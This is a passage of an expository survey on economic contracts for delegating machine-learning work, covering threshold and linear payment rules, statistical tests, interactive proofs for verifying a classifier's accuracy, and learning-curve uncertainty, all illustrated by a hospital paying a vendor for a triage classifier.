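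### Planning for the worst distribution

Some principals have neither competing agents nor repeated dealings. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies such a principal in Holmström's setting, where an agent reports a number and the principal's rule turns the report into an action. The principal knows the bias, which is the difference between her ideal action and the agent's. She chooses the rule with the best expected payoff under the worst possible distribution.

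In the earlier triage example, the hospital chose a ceiling of 26 per cent because it knew that the right share of urgent patients was equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 30 per cent. Without that knowledge, it can't count on the ceiling to reduce its loss. If the right share is always below 22 per cent, the vendor always overshoots by 4 points and the loss is 16, the same as with no ceiling.

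McGovern and colleagues let the principal answer each report with a lottery over actions. When losses are squared errors, only a lottery's mean and variance matter. Both sides dislike variance, but an agent whose ideal action is high will accept more of it in return for a higher mean. The principal can therefore use variance to tell high cases from low ones while keeping the mean below what the agent wants.

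The method helps most when the two sides disagree strongly. Suppose the vendor prefers a share 10 points above the right one. Without lotteries, the hospital can't bring its worst-case loss below 100. It can fix the share at 20 per cent and be 10 points out at either extreme, or it can let the vendor's report matter and be at least 10 points out in some other case. With lotteries, its rule could look like this:

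| Right share reported | Average share applied | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 0 |
| 15% | 22.0% | 4.2 points |
| 20% or more | 25.0% | 6.4 points |

The vendor does best by reporting truthfully, and the hospital's expected loss never exceeds 67. With the original bias of 4 points, a rule of the same kind reduces the worst-case loss only from 16 to 15.7.

When the agent wants more than the principal does, the best rule generally has up to three regions. At the low end, where the bias is small enough, the agent gets exactly what he wants. In the middle, each report leads to its own lottery, and at the top, all reports lead to the same lottery. If the vendor wanted at least 20 points more than the right share, the lowest share he could want would be at least as high as the highest the hospital could want. The hospital should then ignore him and fix the share at 20 per cent.

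This is consistent with the impossibility result for a single agent. The hospital knows the right share lies between 10 and 30 per cent, so it knows how large its errors can be, and it aims to minimise its worst-case loss rather than to secure a fraction of the first best. It can also apply any share, whereas a principal in delegated search can adopt only a solution the agent has found.

| Missing assumption | What the principal may lose | Remedy | What the remedy secures |
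|---|---|---|---|
| She can verify a proposal's value | All but 1/*n* of the first best | Cap the known bias | A third of the best menu, with independent values |
| Verification is free | Any fixed fraction of the first best | Inspect one proposal, or adopt the option with the best average unseen | A third of the best deterministic mechanism, if consulting the agent is free |
| She knows the distribution, in a single purchase | Any fixed fraction of the first best | Let agents who see each other's options compete | At least the runner-up's best option |
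| She knows the distribution, in repeated purchases from a short-sighted agent | Any fixed fraction in the early rounds | Adjust the threshold after each round | Average regret that shrinks to zero |
| She knows the distribution, in repeated purchases from a far-sighted agent | A constant amount per round, if he hides good options | React to proposals after a delay | Average regret that shrinks to zero, if he discounts the future and no option earns him too little |
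| She knows how likely each right action is | The protection a ceiling gives on average | Answer reports with lotteries | The smallest possible worst-case loss |

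## Paying for a trained classifier by its test accuracy

In the first section, the vendor earned a bonus if its classifier met an agreed standard. A hospital that is already paying for its classifier can also test it on held-back patient records and set a payment for each possible score, rather than only accept or refuse it. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) derives the best payment rule for a client with a fixed budget, and also uses a hospital buying a triage classifier as its example.

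### The hidden training set

In this model, the agent chooses only the number *n* of labelled examples he trains on. More examples cost more, and the principal never learns how many he used. She tests the classifier he delivers on a validation set of *m* examples that she has drawn at random and kept back. If it gets *j* of them right, she pays him *t*(*j*), a sum between 0 and her budget *B*.

Both sides know in advance how likely each score is for each size of training set. This is more than an ordinary learning curve, which gives only the average accuracy for each size. A hospital would usually have to estimate these probabilities from a small pilot set, but the results here assume that it knows them exactly.

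A low score may again be due to bad luck, either in the records the vendor trained on or in the ones the hospital tests on. A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time will classify 7 or fewer of 10 test records correctly about a third of the time. In the data that Saig and colleagues studied, luck in the test records accounted for most of the variation in scores.

The principal wants the most accurate classifier her budget can buy, and unspent money is worth nothing to her. The hospital in the first section, by contrast, kept whatever it didn't pay out. The first best is the accuracy she would reach by spending the whole budget on training data herself.

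Because only the budget limits her, she can start by finding the smallest budget that would make the agent choose each size of training set. She then picks the size with the highest expected accuracy among those she can afford.

### Flat fees and fixed shares

Suppose the vendor already has a classifier that is right 60 per cent of the time. At a cost of 10, he can label enough records to raise its accuracy to 80 per cent. The hospital will use 10 records to test whichever classifier he delivers.

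As before, a flat fee buys the least effort, so the hospital would get the old classifier however much it paid.

A linear contract pays the share *j*/*m* of the budget, so the vendor expects 0.6*B* for the old classifier and 0.8*B* for the better one. The difference of 0.2*B* has to cover his cost of 10, which requires a budget of 50. Most of that money doesn't motivate him, since he would collect 30 on average for the classifier he already had. A longer test doesn't reduce the required budget, because the average payment depends only on the average score. If the hospital pays only in proportion to the number of correct answers above 6, it still needs a budget of about 27.8.

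Saig and colleagues mention concurrent work on delegated data collection that favours linear contracts, but in that work the principal also cares about how much she pays.

### The cheapest contract when there is one shortcut

Let *f*₁(*j*) be the probability of *j* correct answers after low effort and *f*₂(*j*) the probability after high effort, and let *c* be the extra cost of high effort. Under any contract, working hard raises the vendor's expected pay by

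Σ [*f*₂(*j*) − *f*₁(*j*)] × *t*(*j*),

where the sum runs over all possible scores. He works hard if this is at least *c*.

No payment can exceed *B*, so the sum is largest when the hospital pays the full *B* for every score that is more likely under high effort and nothing for the others. Paying for a score that is more likely under low effort would make low effort more attractive.

The sum is then *B* times the total variation distance between the two distributions,

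*d* = ½ Σ |*f*₂(*j*) − *f*₁(*j*)|.

This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no score can come from both. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of scores. The smallest budget that makes the vendor work hard is therefore

*B* = *c* / *d*.

In the first section, the smallest bonus was the cost of effort divided by the increase in the chance of success from effort. The same rule applies here, except that the hospital now chooses which scores count as success. The total variation distance is the largest increase that any choice can give.

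With 10 validation records, the probabilities are as follows:

| Correct answers | 60% classifier | 80% classifier | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.367 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.251 | 0.088 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.215 | 0.201 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.121 | 0.302 | *B* |
| 9 | 0.040 | 0.268 | *B* |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.107 | *B* |

The hospital should pay for 8 or more correct answers. The better classifier reaches that score with probability 0.678 and the old one with probability 0.167, so the distance is about 0.51 and the budget is 10/0.51, or about 19.6. The vendor then expects to collect 13.3 and keep 3.3 after his costs, the same as he would expect from submitting the old classifier. The hospital would need a budget of 20.1 with a threshold of 7 and 30.4 with a threshold of 9.

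If the hospital tests on 100 records, it should pay if the classifier gets 71 or more right. The better classifier does so about 98.9 per cent of the time and the old one only 1.5 per cent of the time. The distance rises to about 0.974 and the budget falls to about 10.3, barely more than the labels cost the vendor. The larger test therefore cuts the budget by 9.3, so it is worth running if collecting and labelling the extra 90 records costs less than that.

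In the 10-record example, a principal who wanted to minimize her average payment would instead pay only for a perfect score. The prize would have to be about 98.7, but her average payment would fall from 13.3 to 10.6. With 100 records, the better classifier gets a perfect score about once in 5 billion tests, and the prize would have to be about 49 billion. Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical because even a slight dislike of risk would deter the agent.

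If a vendor insists on a guaranteed minimum, the best contract adds that minimum to every payment, and the required budget rises by the same amount.

### A contract as a statistical test

Statisticians have long studied how to decide which of two distributions a result came from. Here, a test can err by crediting a lazy vendor with high effort (a type 1 error) or by failing to credit a hard-working one (a type 2 error).

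Saig and colleagues turn each contract into a test by reading *t*(*j*)/*B* as the probability that the test attributes a score of *j* to high effort. The two error probabilities then add up to

Σ *f*₁(*j*) *t*(*j*)/*B* + Σ *f*₂(*j*) [1 − *t*(*j*)/*B*] = 1 − (1/*B*) Σ [*f*₂(*j*) − *f*₁(*j*)] *t*(*j*).

The last sum is how much more the vendor expects to be paid if he works hard, and it has to be at least *c*. So a contract makes him work hard exactly when the errors of its test add up to at most 1 − *c*/*B*, which means that a test with smaller errors needs a smaller budget.

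The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best test. Textbooks often state it for a test with a fixed type 1 error. Saig and colleagues use a version about the sum of the two errors, which is smallest when the test always picks the distribution under which the outcome is more likely. This minimum is 1 − *d*. In the example with 10 records, the errors are 0.167 and 0.322, which add up to 0.489, equal to 1 − 10/19.6 up to rounding. The result about contracts can be derived from the lemma, and it also gives a new proof of the lemma when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

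The hospital knows the vendor's costs and the contract, so when it applies this test it can work out that he made the effort. It must still refuse to pay for a score of 7, even though it knows he was only unlucky. If he expected the hospital to forgive bad luck, he would have no reason to buy the labels.

### Many possible levels of effort

A real vendor can choose among many training set sizes, and the contract has to make the intended size at least as profitable as every other one. Each alternative adds one linear inequality, so the hospital can find the cheapest contract by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. But this contract may set a different payment for each score, which makes it harder to explain and agree on.

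Contracts that pay either *B* or nothing for each score are simpler to state but can be harder to find. Saig and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest such contract is NP-hard in general. They start from the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula satisfies every clause. They then turn each variable into a score that the principal can choose whether to pay for, and each clause into an action that the agent must not prefer. An efficient method for finding the cheapest contract would therefore also solve the logical problem efficiently.

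The problem becomes easier when higher scores are always better evidence of effort. The monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) requires that whenever one action costs more than another, the probability of a score under the costlier action, divided by its probability under the cheaper one, rises with the score. In the example, each additional correct answer multiplies this ratio by 8/3, so it crosses 1 only once, between 7 correct answers (about 0.94) and 8 (2.5). With two levels of effort, the best contract therefore pays for every score above some threshold.

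MLRP fails if, for example, the vendor's cheap method is erratic and gives accuracies of 50 and 90 per cent equally often, while careful work always gives 80 per cent. The cheap method is then more likely than careful work to score 10 out of 10, so the cheapest contract pays for 7, 8 or 9 correct answers but not for 10. In practice, a vendor with an excellent classifier could raise its chance of being paid by deliberately making the classifier worse.

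With more than two levels of effort, even MLRP doesn't guarantee that a threshold contract is best. Saig and colleagues give an example with 10 validation records:

| Effort | Accuracy | Cost | Chance of 7 or more | Chance of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0.172 | 0.055 |
| Moderate | 65% | 0.45 | 0.514 | 0.262 |
| High | 80% | 1 | 0.879 | 0.678 |

Suppose the principal wants high effort. Paying 1.32 for 8 or more correct answers is enough to make the agent prefer high effort to moderate effort. But high effort would then earn him only 0.90 on average and cost him 1, so he would make no effort and hope for a lucky score. To rule out both moderate effort and no effort with a threshold contract, she needs a budget of 1.60 if the threshold is 8 and 1.51 if it is 7. The contract with the smallest budget has two steps, paying 1.10 for a score of 7 and 1.46 for anything higher.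 Its budget is about 3 per cent smaller than that of the best threshold contract.

The single threshold fails here because effort has increasing returns. Going from no effort to moderate effort raises the chance of scoring 8 or more by 0.46 per unit of cost, and going from moderate to high effort raises it by 0.76. An agent who finds the first step worthwhile will therefore also want to take the second, so the tempting alternative to high effort is no effort, not moderate effort.

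Saig and colleagues rule this out with a stronger condition, concave MLRP. It concerns the lowest score that is at least as likely under the most expensive action as under the second most expensive. The chance of reaching this score must rise more and more slowly as the cost of the action increases. The best contract for inducing the most expensive action is then a threshold contract, and the principal can find it by comparing that action with only the second most expensive. The condition holds for a standard model in which the error rate falls as a power of the training-set size, as long as the smallest training set isn't too small.

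Diminishing returns make the contract simpler, but they can make the last few points of accuracy very expensive. Suppose moderate effort in the example gave an accuracy of 75 per cent instead of 65. The principal could then get 75 per cent with a budget of about 0.75, but would need 3.61 for 80 per cent. The extra effort costs the agent only 0.55, but it raises his chance of winning the prize only slightly, because the two classifiers perform similarly on 10 records. The prize must therefore be large to make the effort worthwhile.

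When it isn't clear whether the condition holds, the principal can try what Saig and colleagues call the single binding action algorithm. For each alternative, it calculates the cheapest contract that would make the agent prefer the intended action to that alternative alone, then checks whether he would still choose the intended action when all the alternatives are available. If he would, the contract is optimal, because having to rule out more alternatives can't lower the minimum cost. If the algorithm fails for every alternative, the principal can still use linear programming. In the example with three levels of effort, it fails for both alternatives.

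### What measured learning curves show

Saig and colleagues tested the theory on the Learning Curves Database, which records how accurately many learning methods classify new examples after training on between 16 and 32,768 examples. They concentrated on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and set the agent's cost at 1 per training example. In these experiments, the principal knew the learning curves.

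They first set a target accuracy of 85 per cent and varied the size of the validation set. As in the invented example, a larger validation set lowered the required budget, but for realistic sizes the budget stayed above the cost of the training data.

They also compared neural networks with gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The two learning curves cross twice. A client who trained the classifier herself would pay the same for either method at these points, but a client who delegates would not:

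| Average accuracy | Training examples needed by both methods | Extra budget needed for boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| About 74% | 362 | About −100 |
| About 94% | 23,170 | About 100,000 |

At 94 per cent, the difference in budget is more than four times the cost of the data, because the budget depends on how easily the principal can tell the intended effort from a cheaper alternative. At 74 per cent, the boosted trees are overtaking the neural network, so their curve is steeper and the use of less data is easier to detect from the score. At 94 per cent, the neural network is overtaking the boosted trees and has this advantage instead. A principal who delegates therefore has reason to prefer a method that is still improving quickly at the accuracy she wants.

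Saig and colleagues calculated the cheapest contract for eight learning methods and every training-set size that a contract could induce the agent to use, with 10 validation examples. A threshold contract was optimal in 92.6 per cent of cases. Their fast algorithm found the best contract in 87.4 per cent of cases, and when it did, it was about 1,000 times faster than linear programming. Restricting the principal to threshold contracts raised the required budget by only 0.26 per cent on average, and by 1.45 per cent for the worst method.

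Threshold contracts were always optimal for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, but were optimal in 82.4 per cent of cases for boosted trees. For the perceptron, an early, very simple neural network, MLRP held in 68.8 per cent of cases, yet a threshold contract was optimal in 93.8 per cent, so the conditions in the theorems are sufficient but not necessary. These percentages come from a single dataset of digits and a very small validation set, so they are weak evidence about patient records.

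### When the agent may want to deceive

A contract works because the principal can predict what a profit-seeking agent will do. If the hospital has misjudged the vendor's costs, or if someone else is paying him to deliver a bad classifier, the bonus may have no effect. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) assumes nothing about the agent's motives. The agent must prove that his classifier is good through an exchange of messages in which any liar has only a small probability of succeeding.

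A classifier is good if its error rate is at most *ε* above the lowest in some fixed class of classifiers, such as all rules that mark a patient as urgent when a risk score exceeds some cut-off. The protocol must ensure that an honest agent who follows it gets a good classifier accepted with probability at least 1 − *δ*. It must also ensure that the principal accepts a bad classifier with probability at most *δ*, whatever a dishonest agent does and however much computing power he has.

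Measuring accuracy isn't enough to meet these conditions. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who asks a million dollars for a model with 80 per cent accuracy on a validation set. The buyer can easily check the 80 per cent, but it could be the best possible accuracy on this problem or far below it. If she knows that the class contains a nearly perfect classifier, she can tell from a small test how close the model is to the best. Otherwise, the seller has to convince her that no classifier in the class does much better.

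Ordinary cryptographic proofs that a computer ran a program correctly don't solve this problem. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a vendor may run the promised training program correctly on skewed data, or may do everything right and still get a poor model.

For a rule with a single cut-off, the agent can prove a lower bound on the error rate by pointing to two groups of patients. Suppose 8 per cent of all patients are urgent but have risk scores below 40, and another 8 per cent are not urgent but have scores of 40 or more. Any cut-off below 40 wrongly marks everyone in the second group as urgent, and any cut-off of 40 or more misses everyone in the first, so every cut-off has an error rate of at least 8 per cent. The hospital can check the sizes of both groups with a modest random sample. A cut-off at exactly 40 misclassifies both groups and has an error rate of 16 per cent, so it makes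 at most twice as many errors as the best possible cut-off.

The saving is larger for rules with *d* separate cut-offs, each applying to a different range of scores. Learning such a rule takes a number of labelled examples proportional to *d*. If the agent instead sends *d* pairs of groups, the principal can check them all together with a number of examples that grows only with √*d*, apart from logarithmic factors. She tests whether a random sample matches the group sizes he claims. According to Shafer, he and Saachi Mutreja proved in 2023 that verification for any class of comparable complexity requires at least order √*d* examples, unless the principal can assume that a nearly perfect classifier exists.

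For some classes of classifiers, checking that a classifier is close to the best in its class takes nearly as many examples as learning one. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the correct label is always 1, but every classifier in the class wrongly labels exactly half of the possible inputs 0. The best classifier is the one whose mistakes fall on the rarest inputs, so the principal has to learn a great deal about how common the inputs are to check that a classifier comes close to it.

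The agent can also help when he has a kind of access to data that the principal lacks. In another protocol, the principal asks him for the labels of particular inputs and mixes in some from her own random sample, whose labels she already knows. He can't tell which these are, so he risks being caught if he lies. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives further protocols in which the principal needs far fewer labels than the agent, even if both have the same kind of access.

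Interactive proofs can also reduce the work needed for an ordinary accuracy test. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider a client who can collect fresh cases easily but needs much more effort to judge the model's answers. Suppose the hospital draws 2,500 new patient records, has the vendor report which ones the classifier got right, and asks its own doctors to check 150 at random. To overstate the accuracy by 2 percentage points, the vendor has to lie about 50 records, and the doctors have about a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one of these. To detect a discrepancy of size *g*, the hospital needs on the order of 1/*g*² records, but its doctors only have to check on the order of 1/*g* records. Couteau and colleagues prove that the hospital generally can't do this with fewer records. They assume that the client collects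 the records after the vendor has finished training, since otherwise the vendor could tune the classifier to the test.

A proof alone doesn't give the vendor a reason to do the work, but the hospital can give him one by paying a fixed price for a classifier with an accepted proof. Suppose careless work always gives a bad classifier. A careful vendor is then paid with probability at least 1 − *δ* and a careless one with probability at most *δ*. By the same calculation as before, a price of *c*/(1 − 2*δ*) is enough to make the vendor work carefully. If the extra cost *c* is 10 and *δ* is 0.05, the price is about 11.1. To set the price, the hospital needs to know what careful work and the proof cost the vendor, but not the learning curve.

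## Setting the payment when the difficulty of the task is unknown

To set the thresholds in the previous section, the hospital must know how accurate a classifier the vendor can train and at what cost. A hospital that has never trained one rarely knows this. The best attainable accuracy depends on how well patient records predict urgency. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2023) points out that general methods for estimating that accuracy need almost as much data as training a model that reaches it.

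The shape of the learning curve is uncertain too. Using *LCDB 1.1*, an enlarged version of the Learning Curves Database, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found that about 14 per cent of curves clearly violate the usual assumption that more data always helps, but by diminishing amounts. The figure was 28 per cent for neural networks of the kind that Saig and colleagues used, and only 2 per cent for gradient-boosted trees. Some classifiers got worse with more data and never recovered, and others improved abruptly when the training set reached a certain size.

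The hospital can either estimate the curve or choose a contract that works without it.

### Estimating the curve from a pilot set

Saig and colleagues gave the principal a pilot set of *k* labelled examples. She trains her own small classifiers on parts of it, measures their accuracy, and fits a curve of the form

accuracy = *a* − *bn*^(−*c*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *a* is the level at which the curve flattens out. She then extends the curve to larger *n* and picks the contract that would buy the most accuracy if the curve were right. A fitted curve of this form always rises, so in her calculations a better score is always evidence of more data, whatever the real curve does.

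She must decide how to divide the pilot set. With the sizes recorded in the database, 1,000 examples are enough for one training run at each size from 16 to 256, or for five runs at each size from 16 to 64. Repeating runs reduces the effect of chance, while larger runs are closer to the sizes the agent will use. In the experiments, reaching larger sizes mattered much more, and a single run at each size gave the best contracts.

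Saig and colleagues measured the benefit of delegating by dividing the size of the agent's training set by the pilot set's size, *k*. With one run per size, this ratio started at about 10, rose to about 30 near *k* = 190 and fell back to about 10 towards *k* = 1,000. It fell because the budget was fixed, so the agent's training set couldn't keep growing in proportion to the pilot set. The training set was still larger near *k* = 1,000 (about 10,000 examples) than near *k* = 190 (about 5,700), so the fall doesn't mean that a larger pilot set leads to a worse classifier. The ratio also somewhat overstates the benefit of delegating, because it compares the agent's classifier with one trained on the pilot set alone, although the principal could have spent her budget on more data.

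The extrapolation is long, because a pilot set of 190 examples allows single runs up to size 64, and the resulting contract made the agent use about 90 times that many examples.

### Why it is safer to aim low

Underestimating the curve reduced the principal's accuracy gradually, but overestimating it even slightly made accuracy collapse, because the agent gave up on the target and used the smallest training set available.

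To see why, suppose the best attainable accuracy is 90 per cent and a classifier trained on *n* records falls short of it by 1/√*n*. With 100 records it reaches 80 per cent, and with 10,000 it reaches 89. Each record costs the vendor 1 to label, and he already has a classifier with 60 per cent accuracy. The hospital has a budget of 10,000 and a test set large enough that chance doesn't affect the measured accuracy.

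If the hospital knows the curve, it offers the whole 10,000 for an accuracy of 89 per cent, and the vendor breaks even. If it underestimates the curve by half a point, it asks for 88.5 per cent. The vendor labels about 4,400 records to reach exactly that accuracy, and the hospital loses half a point. If it overestimates the curve by half a point, it asks for 89.5 per cent, which would take 40,000 records. The vendor hands over the old classifier instead, and the hospital loses 29 points. Even a target of 89.1 per cent would take about 12,300 records, more than the prize would cover.

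The asymmetry remains when the test is short enough for luck to affect the result. In the earlier example with 10 test records, careful work cost 10 and raised accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, and the smallest sufficient budget was 19.6. A hospital that believed careful work raised accuracy to 85 per cent would calculate a budget of 15.3. Careful work would then raise the vendor's expected pay by only 7.8, less than its cost, so he wouldn't do it. A hospital that believed careful work raised accuracy to only 75 per cent would set aside 25.4, which is more than necessary, but the vendor would do the work.

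The hospital should therefore set the threshold somewhat below its best estimate. In the example with 10,000 records, a target of 88 per cent keeps the vendor working as long as the best attainable accuracy is at least 89 per cent. If the hospital's original estimate was right, it gives up one percentage point by setting the lower target.

All this assumes the vendor knows the curve himself. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) shows that when an agent chooses between two actions, even a small error in his beliefs can change the form of the best contract and substantially reduce what the principal earns.

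### Paying a share of the accuracy

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues look for a contract that needs no estimate of the best attainable accuracy. In their model, a classifier trained on *n* examples has an expected accuracy of

1 − *θ* − *d*/*n*^*p*.

Here *θ* is the lowest error rate anyone could reach, *d* reflects the complexity of the learning method, and *p* is the rate at which extra data reduces the remaining error. The invented curve above has *θ* = 0.1, *d* = 1 and *p* = 1/2. Each example costs the agent *α*. The principal's payoff is the accuracy minus *β* times the payment, so she keeps any money she doesn't spend.

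In the first best, the principal knows *θ* and can infer *n* exactly from the score. She asks for examples up to the point where one more would cost as much as it adds, and pays the agent only what they cost to acquire.

Under a linear contract, she pays *c* times the measured accuracy. The agent adds examples until the next one would earn him less than it costs, which happens at

*n* = (*cpd*/*α*)^(1/(*p*+1)).

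The unknown *θ* doesn't appear in this formula, because a harder task lowers his accuracy by the same amount whatever *n* he chooses. The difficulty affects only whether the job pays enough for him to accept it.

The size of the test set doesn't appear either, because a linear contract's average payment depends only on the average score. The hospital could test the classifier on a single patient and pay *c* if it classifies that patient correctly. A larger test set would make the payment vary less, which would matter to a vendor who dislikes risk.

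Ananthakrishnan and colleagues recommend paying out a share *s* of the value of the accuracy, where

*s* = *βc* = 1/(*p* + 1)^((*p*+1)/*p*).

At this share, the expected accuracy of the delivered classifier equals the principal's first-best payoff, which is the first-best accuracy minus the cost of the data. She gives away the share *s*, so she keeps a fraction 1 − *s* of the first-best payoff. This fraction is 75 per cent for *p* = 1 and about 70 per cent for *p* = 1/2. It falls towards the general guarantee of 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, as *p* approaches zero.

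To set this share, she needs to know *p* and how she values accuracy against money, but not *θ*, *d* or the agent's costs. The guarantee holds if *θ* is below a known bound and examples are cheap enough for the agent to accept the job at that bound. A rough estimate of *p* is probably enough, since the share only varies between 25 and 37 per cent for *p* up to 1. The formula for accuracy is a stronger assumption. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that such rates are exact for some learning tasks but usually only upper bounds on the error, and an agent who learns the true curve may respond differently.

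The guaranteed share can also be very generous. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth 20,000 to the hospital, so a perfect classifier would be worth 2 million. In the first best, the vendor labels 10,000 records and the hospital nets 1.77 million. With the recommended share of about 29.6 per cent, he labels about 4,400 records and the hospital gets 88.5 per cent accuracy. But it pays him about 524,000 for work that cost him 4,400, and nets about 1.25 million.

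A share of 1.5 per cent would net the hospital 1.69 million, or 96 per cent of the first best. To find the best share, the hospital would need to know the labelling cost and the curve. But the share doesn't have to be precise, since any share between 0.5 and 5 per cent nets the hospital at least 1.65 million.

The benchmark also measures accuracy from zero, although the vendor's old classifier is already right 60 per cent of the time. The hospital could take that classifier for free and get 1.2 million, only slightly less than it nets with the recommended share.

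### When the vendor knows how hard the task is

With a larger test set, the principal can use the score to find out how hard the task is. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that she loses at most *ε* to chance in the test score if she has on the order of (1/*ε*²) log(*d*/*ε*) test examples. Training a classifier that is within *ε* of the best takes on the order of *d*/*ε*² examples. When the method is complex (large *d*), she can therefore have enough data to judge a classifier reliably but far too little to train one.

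Suppose the hospital thinks the best attainable accuracy is equally likely to be 90 or 80 per cent, and the vendor knows which it is. In the first best, he labels 10,000 records in either case and delivers 89 or 79 per cent. If the hospital offers a payment of 10,000 for either accuracy, a vendor with the easy task will claim it is hard. He needs only 83 records to reach 79 per cent, so he keeps more than 9,900 of the payment.

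To make him deliver 89 per cent, the hospital has to let him earn at least as much as he would by pretending. Economists call this extra profit an information rent. The hospital can reduce it by asking for less when the task is hard and paying correspondingly less, because pretending then brings in less money:

| Menu | If the best is 90% | If the best is 80% | Hospital's average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
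| First best | 89% for 10,000 | 79% for 10,000 | 1,670,000 |
| Same accuracies, with a rent | 89% for 19,900 | 79% for 10,000 | 1,665,000 |
| Best menu | 89% for 16,200 | 78.7% for 6,300 | 1,666,100 |

The hospital loses very little here because labels are cheap compared with the value of accuracy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compute the best menu for any finite list of possible difficulties by solving a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can do efficiently.

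Real vendors usually discover the difficulty as they work. If two possible error rates differ by *g*, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that the agent needs a number of examples proportional to 1/*g*² to tell them apart. When *g* is large, he learns the difficulty early, and the principal can offer nearly the same menu as before. When *g* is small, learning the difficulty costs more than it is worth, and she should ask for a single accuracy that he can reach profitably in either case, such as the target of 88 per cent when the best accuracy is 89 or 90. In their numerical tests, the better of the two approaches gave the principal close to what she would get from a fully informed agent when *g* was small or large, but fell further short for values in between.

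An agent may also hide good news that he learns while working. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) studies a project whose agent may privately find out that it is promising. Once he knows this, a small bonus for success is enough to keep him working, so he has a reason to hide the finding and keep collecting the larger bonuses meant for an agent who is still unsure. The best contract pays bonuses that depend only on when he succeeds, without asking him for reports. Until a date chosen by the principal, these bonuses are large enough to keep even an agent who is still unsure working. If the finding would instead be bad news, under some conditions she can stop the project when he reports it, and he has no reason to lie.

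### Thresholds and shares compared

Saig and colleagues favour thresholds and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues favour shares, mainly because their principals want different things. With a fixed budget of 10,000, a threshold of 89 per cent gets the hospital 89 per cent accuracy. Under a linear contract that pays 10,000 times the score, most of the money again pays for accuracy the vendor already had, so he labels only about 290 records and accuracy is 84 per cent. The hospital can't make up for this by paying more, because its budget is fixed.

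A hospital that keeps its unspent money can pay more whenever the extra accuracy is worth it. It then matters less that a share is a wasteful incentive, and more that it still works when the task is harder than expected. The next table gives the hospital's net value in thousands on the running example, again with a test set so large that luck plays no part:

| Contract | Best attainable 91% | 90% | 89% | 80% |
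|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 1,790 | 1,770 | 1,750 | 1,570 |
| 10,000 for reaching 89% | 1,770 | 1,770 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 for reaching 88% | 1,750 | 1,750 | 1,750 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 for reaching 79% | 1,570 | 1,570 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| Share of 1.5% | 1,713 | 1,693 | 1,673 | 1,496 |
| Share of 29.6% | 1,260 | 1,246 | 1,231 | 1,105 |

If the hospital knows the best attainable accuracy to within a point or two, a cautious threshold is the best choice, even when the hospital keeps any money it doesn't spend. If the best attainable accuracy could be anywhere between 80 and 91 per cent, a small share is better unless the task turns out to be very hard. The guaranteed share of 29.6 per cent does worst in most of these cases, and when the best attainable accuracy is 80 per cent, it leaves the hospital worse off than taking the old classifier without paying.

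The principal also needs to know less to set a share than to set a threshold, because a share depends only on the average score and not on how scores vary around it. Zuo (2026) proves in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* that if the principal knows only the average result of each level of effort, no contract has a better worst case than the best linear one.

The proof for a single score is short. The hospital can't rule out that every classifier gets either all the test records right or all of them wrong, with probabilities that match its average score. In that case, only a contract's payments for the lowest and highest scores matter, so a straight line between those two payments gives the vendor the same expected pay and the same incentive to work. The line also gives him the same expected pay under every other distribution with those averages, so its worst case is at least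 as good as the original contract's. Zuo credits this result for one score to work from 2019 and extends it to several tasks measured at once. He also cites Gabriel Carroll's 2015 proof that linear contracts have the best worst case when the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent.

On a long test of independently chosen patients, though, a classifier's score will be close to its true accuracy. The all-or-nothing case can then occur only if training itself produces either perfect or useless classifiers. A hospital that can rule this out can safely use a threshold, provided it also knows roughly what accuracy is achievable.

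### Learning the terms by trial

A principal who buys many classifiers can adjust the contract as she goes. Dütting and colleagues study a setting in which she meets an agent in each of *S* rounds, with unknown costs and abilities drawn from the same unknown distribution. If she uses only linear contracts, her total shortfall from the best linear contract is of order *S*^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If she may set a separate payment for each of *m* outcomes, no method can guarantee a shortfall from the best such contract below order *S*^(1−1/(*m*+2)). A test on 10 records has 11 possible scores, so *m* = 11. Over 1,000 rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is then about 100 for linear contracts and at least about 590 for general ones. The best general contract may be better than the best linear one, but she would need far more rounds to find it.

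She could also learn from a sample of agents whose costs and abilities she has already measured. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) studies how many such agents she needs to find a nearly optimal contract, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (2026) studies the same question for linear contracts.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider an agent who can collect data from several populations but doesn't know which one matches the principal's. He learns from his payments how well each classifier did. In their scheme, the principal pays a full share for the first *T*^(3/4) of *T* rounds, then stops paying and uses a classifier picked at random from those he has delivered. With 10,000 rounds, she pays in the first 1,000. Her total shortfall is of order *T*^(3/4), compared with *T*^(2/3) if she did the learning herself.

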